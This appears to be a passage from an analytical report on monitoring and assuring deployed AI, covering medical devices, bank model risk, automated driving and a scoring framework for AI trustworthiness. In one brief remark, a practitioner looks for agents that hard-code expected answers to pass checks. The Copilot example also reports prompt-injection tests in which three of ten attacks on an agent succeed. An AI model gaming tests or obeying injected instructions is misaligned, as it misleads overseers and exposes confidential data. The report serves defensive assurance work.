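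One suggestion is for radiologists to read a random sample of the X-rays that software has called normal. In an invented example, software clears 20,000 X-rays a year and radiologists reread 1,000 of them. If they find three missed abnormalities, the best estimate is 60 misses for the year, though the true number could plausibly be from about 12 to 175. If they find none, there could still be as many as 60 misses. The hospital would have to decide in advance whether that is precise enough.

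The review would work best if the hospital mixed these X-rays into radiologists' ordinary work without marking them, because a radiologist who knows that the software found nothing may look less carefully. Mixing them in would also give trainees normal X-rays to learn from and help radiologists remember what normal looks like, which they may forget if they see only abnormal ones.

Before any of this, the profession would have to agree on what "normal" means. An old, stable scar may be unremarkable in an elderly patient with lung disease but worrying in a 25-year-old. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. Reviewers should therefore check whether the report was suitable for that patient as well as whether the software read the image correctly.

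Nobody has settled who would be liable for a mistake. Suppliers' instructions usually make the clinician responsible, which makes little sense when no clinician is involved. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible, and others the hospital. Patients are also wary. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% supported it working alone.

### Rules for updating and monitoring medical AI

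By the end of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,451 medical devices that use AI, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026). The FDA reviews whether a device is safe and effective before it goes on sale. A separate office certifies patient record software and requires information about the predictive tools in it. The agency that runs Medicare influences hospitals through payments and quality reporting. Conteh and colleagues point out that no single body is responsible for an AI tool throughout its life, and identify weak monitoring after approval as one of four main gaps.

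Approval before sale suits a product that stays the same, but AI developers often want to retrain a model on newer data. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, object that such plans deal with expected changes, while a hospital's patients and treatments can change in ways nobody predicted. An authorised plan also doesn't ensure that a hospital will notice when its model needs an update.

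Al-Horani and Tadesse propose triggers for that decision. A population stability index above 0.1 would start an investigation, and one above 0.2 would trigger retraining. A fall of more than 5% in AUROC would require a review. They also recommend retraining every 6 to 12 months on at least 5,000 patient visits. At the sepsis rate in the study by Wong and colleagues, 5,000 visits would include only about 163 cases, and far fewer in any one age group. Al-Horani and Tadesse say each hospital must adjust the thresholds to its own patients and tolerance for risk.

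In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their medical devices more closely after sale. The UK medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, is preparing clearer standards for approving and monitoring AI. Nash and colleagues want those standards to include a specific route for AI that works without a human reader, with safety thresholds and an agreed method of monitoring.

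### One planned change, from plan to release

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer has FDA authorisation for a tool that predicts sepsis, with a change control plan that lets it retrain the tool for each hospital. Under the plan, the manufacturer can adjust how much weight the model gives each input, but it can't add new inputs, such as nurses' notes, or extend the tool's use to children.

The plan also fixes the test. The manufacturer must set aside the hospital's latest 20,000 visits and keep them out of training. On those visits, the new model must meet three conditions:

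- it catches at least 60% of sepsis cases, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence range
- it flags no more than eight visits for each true case
- its sensitivity doesn't fall by more than five percentage points in any age group.

A year later, the hospital replaces its laboratory equipment and false alarms increase. Its analysts rule out a broken data feed, and the manufacturer then retrains the model.

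| Result on 20,000 visits | Current model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught, out of 600 | 340 (57%) | 396 (66%) |
| Flagged visits per true case | 12 | 7 |
| Caught among patients aged 70 and over, out of 310 | 186 (60%) | 209 (67%) |
| Caught among patients aged 35 to 69, out of 260 | 142 (55%) | 176 (68%) |
| Caught among patients under 35, out of 30 | 12 (40%) | 11 (37%) |

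The retrained model passes because the lower end of the range for its sensitivity is 62% and its rate of false alarms is within the limit. The result for patients under 35 is much less secure, because the three-point fall comes from a single patient. With one more missed case, the fall would have exceeded five points and the model would have failed. It would be better to pool cases from several hospitals for this group.

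The new model then runs silently for four weeks so the hospital can find faults that past records can't reveal, such as a blood result that reaches the software an hour late. After that, the hospital's named clinical lead approves the release. The manufacturer gives the model a new version number and tells staff what has changed. The old version keeps running in the background for three months, which lets the hospital compare the two and switch back if necessary. The hospital also resets its monitoring limits, because the old ones were set for a model that flagged 12 visits for each true case.

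If the manufacturer later wants to add nurses' notes, it can't rely on this plan. That change could affect the model in ways the FDA hasn't considered, so the manufacturer would have to go back to the agency.

### Does live monitoring work?

El Arab and colleagues searched for studies published up to February 2026 and found no trials that tested whether monitoring clinical AI improves patients' health. Most of the direct evidence on monitoring comes from radiology departments in rich countries.

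The few live programmes in their review found faults. Rohren and others (2025) traced false positives from an imaging tool to particular makes of scanner and to flaws in the images, and found a case where a clinician had probably trusted the AI too much. Cook and others (2026) found that some images were not reaching the right software. Staff then changed the routing rules and replaced a model. Thomas and others (2023) had consultants give a second opinion on an AI tool's assessments and investigated why cases were missed. Monitoring can also show that a model needs no repair. Schinkel and others (2023) followed a model for blood cultures and found that its performance stayed stable even as conditions in the hospital changed.

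This is good evidence that monitoring can find faults that staff can fix. It doesn't show whether a cheaper method would have found the same faults, or how many faults went unnoticed. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, calls for research on which measurements should trigger action and on how to check a model when diagnoses are late or scarce. It also recommends that researchers measure alert fatigue and loss of skill alongside accuracy.

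In one hospital study, Cull and others (2023) found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after staff began receiving alerts based on Epic's model. Dutta and colleagues urge caution because the study compared periods before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 sepsis cases and 100 deaths. If the alerts then lead staff to record another 500 mild cases, with ten deaths, the death rate falls from 10% to 7.3% even though the alerts saved no one. The study also did not test whether monitoring the model made the alerts safer.

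The history of Epic's sepsis model offers some evidence that independent checks help. The second version addressed several weaknesses that outside researchers had criticised. When Wong and colleagues set both versions to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the first flagged 7 to 14 visits for each true case, depending on the hospital, and the second flagged 4 to 8. Epic might have improved the model without the criticism, and hospitals could benefit only if they switched versions. In August 2025, almost three years after the second version came out, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

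## Obstacles in industry

Hospitals learned how poorly Epic's first sepsis model performed because outside researchers chose to test it. Large banks have long employed people to look for faults in their own models, and car engineers have long had to document why a vehicle's electronics are safe. Most companies that use AI in ordinary business software have no such tradition. But banks and carmakers are struggling with AI too, because they developed their methods for products that changed slowly and produced results somebody could check.

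### How banks check their models

A bank may use a model to estimate how many borrowers will fail to repay their loans. If the estimate is too low, the bank will lend too much and set aside too little for losses. *Model risk management* is the work of controlling this danger. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on it, known as SR 11-7. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the two agencies and a third regulator replaced that guidance in April 2026.

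The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes *validation* as work that usually comes before a model's first use. Validators examine whether the design suits the purpose and compare the model's outputs with what later happened. Suppose a model predicts that 3% of 20,000 loans, or 600, will go unpaid within a year, but 780 do. If the loans are independent, chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The bank might recalibrate the model, rebuild it or adjust its output by hand. Monitoring continues after validation because the bank's customers, products and markets change.

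The guidance also calls for *effective challenge*, which means critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. Influence is easy to neglect, for example when validators can write critical reports but can't delay a launch.

Banks commonly keep an inventory of their models and check the more important ones more thoroughly. A model's importance depends on its purpose and how much of the business relies on it.

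### What the 2026 guidance leaves out

Footnote 3 of the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still covers other kinds of AI. It therefore applies to a conventional model that flags suspicious payments but not to a language model that reads the same payments, even if either could lead the bank to freeze a customer's account.

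According to the footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that generative and agentic tools are not exempt from oversight, because the general expectations for banks still apply. But each bank must work out for itself how to validate a chatbot, who should challenge it and what result should stop its use. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI agents alone.

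The regulators had some reason for caution. The usual check compares a model's predictions with results, such as whether a loan was repaid, and this doesn't work for a drafted letter, which has no comparable outcome. Yet banks are already using the technology, and because it changes quickly, it needs checking more often.

Even for the models the guidance covers, regulators won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In April the OCC promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI.

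Bank examiners haven't waited for new guidance to ask about AI. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that federal examiners now ask about AI governance, supplier risk and kill switches during routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, as Pape reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

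The OCC (2026) followed in November with a framework for its examiners. It uses the Trump administration's name for AI, "Super Intelligence", and deals mainly with generative and agentic AI. Its sixteen components include testing, performance monitoring, supplier risk and independent challenge. The OCC sensibly advises that risk may depend more on consequences than on technical sophistication. A simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

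However, this framework sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A manager can therefore learn what an examiner may ask, but not which answers would be acceptable.

A bank can still start with the older principles. It can add its chatbot to the model inventory, have someone outside the project test the chatbot on real customer questions, and give that person the power to delay the launch. It can also limit what the chatbot may do until the evidence improves.

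### Automated driving

Car engineers have several standards to work with. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that can't see a pedestrian against a low sun. UL 4600, first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, an assurance case for the claim that a self-driving vehicle is acceptably safe.

UL 4600 also links the safety case to *safety performance indicators*, measurements that can show whether a claim still holds once vehicles are on the road. For example, a company might claim that its cars leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres of space. The indicator would be the number of passes closer than that per 1,000 kilometres. If that number rises, engineers have reason to doubt the claim before a cyclist is hurt.

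Regulators step in at different stages. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to show before approval that they have a system for managing safety, and to report on safety afterwards. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Since 2021 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

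As with aircraft, testing alone can't show that a system meets the strictest targets. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed a software architect who works on driver assistance and aims for at most one failure in 100 million hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target would take about 300 million hours of driving without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving eight hours a day would need more than ten years to do this, and the software would change many times before then.

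The architect said that assurance methods are two to four steps behind the technology, and that "we don't have trustworthiness at all" except for very limited uses. His answer is to plan evidence collection across the next four or five software releases instead of trying to prove each release safe on its own. This makes better use of the driving data, though each new release may invalidate some earlier evidence.

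#### The Cruise crash

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how monitoring can fail inside both a car and a company. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

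Pulling over is often the right response to a minor collision. It was dangerous here because it relied on the car correctly identifying what it had hit. A good safety case would state that assumption as a separate claim, with tests of what the car does when a person is underneath it.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA. In meetings with officials, staff tried to show the video over a poor internet connection and did not describe the dragging themselves. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. In 2024 it paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a further $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

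The car had recorded what happened, so better sensors would not have fixed the reporting. A regulator that receives only a company's summary has to trust the company, and access to the original recordings would let it check the summary.

### Formal frameworks and improvised checks

The architect was one of 18 senior practitioners whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed in March and April 2026. The others worked in areas such as telecoms, defence, banking, energy, government and business software. The study is mainly about how organisations use generative AI to build software. The practitioners largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently and does nothing else, but they disagreed about how to establish that a system meets this standard.

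Practitioners in safety-critical work relied on formal frameworks, meaning written standards, staged tests and required evidence. These differ from *formal methods*, which use mathematics to prove that software meets a specification. One consultant builds underwater robots for energy companies, whose staff imagine an operator pressing a button to send the robot on a mission. He described breaking that vision into about 250 parts, each of which engineers must take seriously.

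Even there, people skip steps. Engineers once gave a $5 million robotic vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. It went off course after its third obstacle, but the kill switch, an older safety practice, stopped and saved it.

Companies that sell business software mostly improvised their checks. Some treat AI as a junior developer whose work a person must review, or use one language model to check another. One practitioner looks for agents that write the expected answer into the code instead of solving the problem. At an aviation company where AI generates 22% of the production code, a manager relies on measured results and feedback from the airline staff who use the software.

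Improvised checks can still be good. At a national digital service, about 94% of development staff use generative AI every day, and its manager compared the lack of outside rules to the "wild west". His team made its own rule that the language model must never receive raw personal data. This rule probably protects citizens better than a long policy that nobody has built into the software.

Bosch and colleagues place each organisation on a five-level scale for assurance. Level 3 means written review procedures and test gates. Level 4 adds automatic checks, monitoring in use and continuous production of evidence. The widest gap in the study was between these two levels. Most of the business software companies were at level 2 or 3. The driver assistance architect put his organisation at level 3, the same level as the aviation company. He worked to much stricter targets because of a safety tradition,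 but his organisation still lacked continuous assurance.

A sample of eighteen people is too small to show how common these obstacles are. The researchers found many of them through their own contacts, heard from few small firms and did not inspect the systems. Fairness did not emerge as a main concern, even though the sample included people working on banking and insurance decisions. The study's focus on building software may partly explain this, but the finding is still worrying because a team is unlikely to monitor something it doesn't think about.

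### Combining results across many systems

A company may run hundreds of AI agents, some built by its own employees, and no director can read every test report. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes combining the test results automatically. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where software continuously checks whether defences are working and reports a company's overall "posture".

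TAIP starts with a claim that managers are willing to stand behind. The team divides the claim into objectives, lists the risks to each objective and attaches tests to each risk. Every test event counts as a success or a failure, and the test's score is the share of successes. The software then works upwards:

*score at one level = sum of (weight × score) for the items below it*

At each level, the software compares the score with a threshold and records a pass or a fail. It converts the top-level score to green, amber or red. The same procedure can combine claims into a result for a system, systems into a result for an organisation, and eventually organisations into an overview of an industry.

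#### Scoring thirteen other frameworks

Lupo and colleagues searched 20,973 records and selected 13 frameworks for auditing AI, none published after 2024. They scored each from 0 to 5 on governance, operations and audit. A score of 4 on all three would mean a framework specifies everything needed for continuous assurance.

None of the thirteen achieved this. Some defined responsibilities and risks but relied on documents that people fill in by hand. NIST's risk framework, for example, scored 2, 1 and 0. One technical proposal scored 4 for operations because it collects evidence continuously, but 0 for governance and audit because it doesn't define an acceptable result.

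The researchers then gave their own framework 4, 4 and 4. They had designed the scale around the features they thought continuous assurance needed, so a high score was likely. They acknowledge this bias and say that strict rules about evidence reduce it, but independent scorers would have reduced it more. The scores also depend on what a framework specifies on paper, and the comparison doesn't test whether any framework catches more faults. The comparison is useful mainly for showing how often existing methods leave out the link between a measurement and a decision.

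#### The Copilot example

To demonstrate TAIP, Lupo and colleagues invented an Australian firm with 2,000 staff that was introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and an agent called PolicyHelper. They took the guardrail on protecting systems and managing data, one of ten in Australia's voluntary AI safety standard, and derived from it the claim that Copilot and PolicyHelper protect data and resist attack. They gave data protection 60% of the weight and resistance to attack or misuse 40%. The right-hand column shows the weights multiplied through to the final score.

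| Test | Result | Weight in final score |
|---|---|---|
| Files carry a sensitivity label | 78% | 21% |
| Rules stop Copilot from summarising sensitive files | 85% | 21% |
| The audit log records people's use of Copilot | 95% | 12% |
| Controls block unapproved AI tools | 90% | 6% |
| PolicyHelper resists prompt injection | 70% | 20% |
| Protection against abusive prompts is switched on | 80% | 12% |
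| Users need extra login checks and approved devices | 90% | 8% |

Data protection scored 85% and passed its 80% threshold. Resistance to attack scored 77% and failed, because three of ten prompt injection attempts succeeded. The overall score was 81.8%, just above the board's threshold of 80%. The verdict was "Green with Exceptions", and it included an order to fix the failure.

#### What the total hides

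The prompt injection test carries 20% of the weight. If every attack succeeded and the other six results were perfect, the total would be exactly 80%, and the claim would still pass. A complete log of people's conversations with PolicyHelper can therefore make up for an attacker extracting a confidential file, even though logging does not prevent the extraction.

The total mixes labelled files with blocked attacks. Lupo and colleagues compare it to a supermarket bill, but a bill adds up prices in one currency. The verdict also depends on the weights. If the board had given data protection 35% of the weight and resistance to attack 65%, the same evidence would have produced 79.8%, a fail.

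Ten attempts are too few for such precision. With three successful attacks in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. That uncertainty alone puts the overall score between about 75% and 86%, so the firm can't tell whether it met its threshold.

The paper also describes the calculation in two ways. In the worked example, the failed branch still contributes its 77%, but elsewhere the researchers write that each branch passes its success or failure up to the next level. If the failed branch counted as zero, the total would be 60% and the verdict red.

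The evidence also needs checking. All the tools in the example come from Microsoft, which also supplies Copilot, and some of the tests check only whether a protection is switched on. TAIP assumes that someone else has verified the tools. The example explains the arithmetic, but because the firm is invented, it can't show that the method is ready for use, as Lupo and colleagues conclude.

TAIP keeps every failed test on record because a total can mask failures. This is an advantage over a bare average, but a director with 200 systems to review may look only at the colours. Srivastava avoids this problem by not calculating an overall score, and does not let strong evidence of one kind replace missing evidence of another.

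An average is more likely to hide a serious failure when it covers a whole company. If 99 agents score 90% and one that makes payments scores 20%, the average is still 89.3%. Requiring every agent to pass would not work either, because at least one of 100 agents would almost always fail by chance. A more useful summary would list every unresolved failure that could cause serious harm and use averages only for the rest.

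It should also show what the agents have in common. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve asks banks to consider risk across all their models together, because several may depend on the same data or assumptions. If 60 of the 100 agents use one supplier's model, one bad update could break all 60 on the same day, and an average of the agents' separate scores would not show that risk.

### Why the checks fall behind

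Pressure to release is the most obvious cause. Several practitioners whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed said AI produces code faster than people can review it. One warned that experienced engineers become more productive with AI while junior ones struggle to judge its output. If companies then train fewer juniors, they will have fewer capable reviewers later.

Banks also face this pressure. The 2026 guidance accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. That is reasonable in an emergency, but the guidance sets no deadline for finishing the validation, so a bank should set one itself.

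Suppliers are another obstacle because they may change a model without notice and often keep its code, data and methods secret. Under the guidance, banks should still monitor the models they buy and compare outputs with outcomes. A bank can do that from outside, but finding the cause of an error is harder without logs or the kind of access to intermediate steps that Resaro had when testing the legal research tool. A large bank may be able to negotiate such access, but a small firm usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

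Assurance also costs small firms more per case. Monitoring that costs £60,000 a year adds 3p per conversation for a firm that handles two million a year, but £3 for one that handles 20,000. Some safeguards need a second model or separate computer systems, which raises the cost further. Few customers ask for outside assurance, so a small firm may earn nothing extra by paying for it. Regulators ease the burden on smaller banks by generally leaving them out of the model guidance, but a wrong answer can cost a small bank's customer as much as a large bank's.

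Finally, companies collect measurements that don't affect any decision. In the Copilot example, PolicyHelper failed its test and the firm had to repair it, but the overall verdict was still green, and the example mentions no restrictions on the agent before the repair. The board could have decided beforehand that PolicyHelper would lose access to confidential files if more than one attack in 100 succeeded. Because three of the ten attacks succeeded, it would then have lost that access the same day, whatever the other six tests found.
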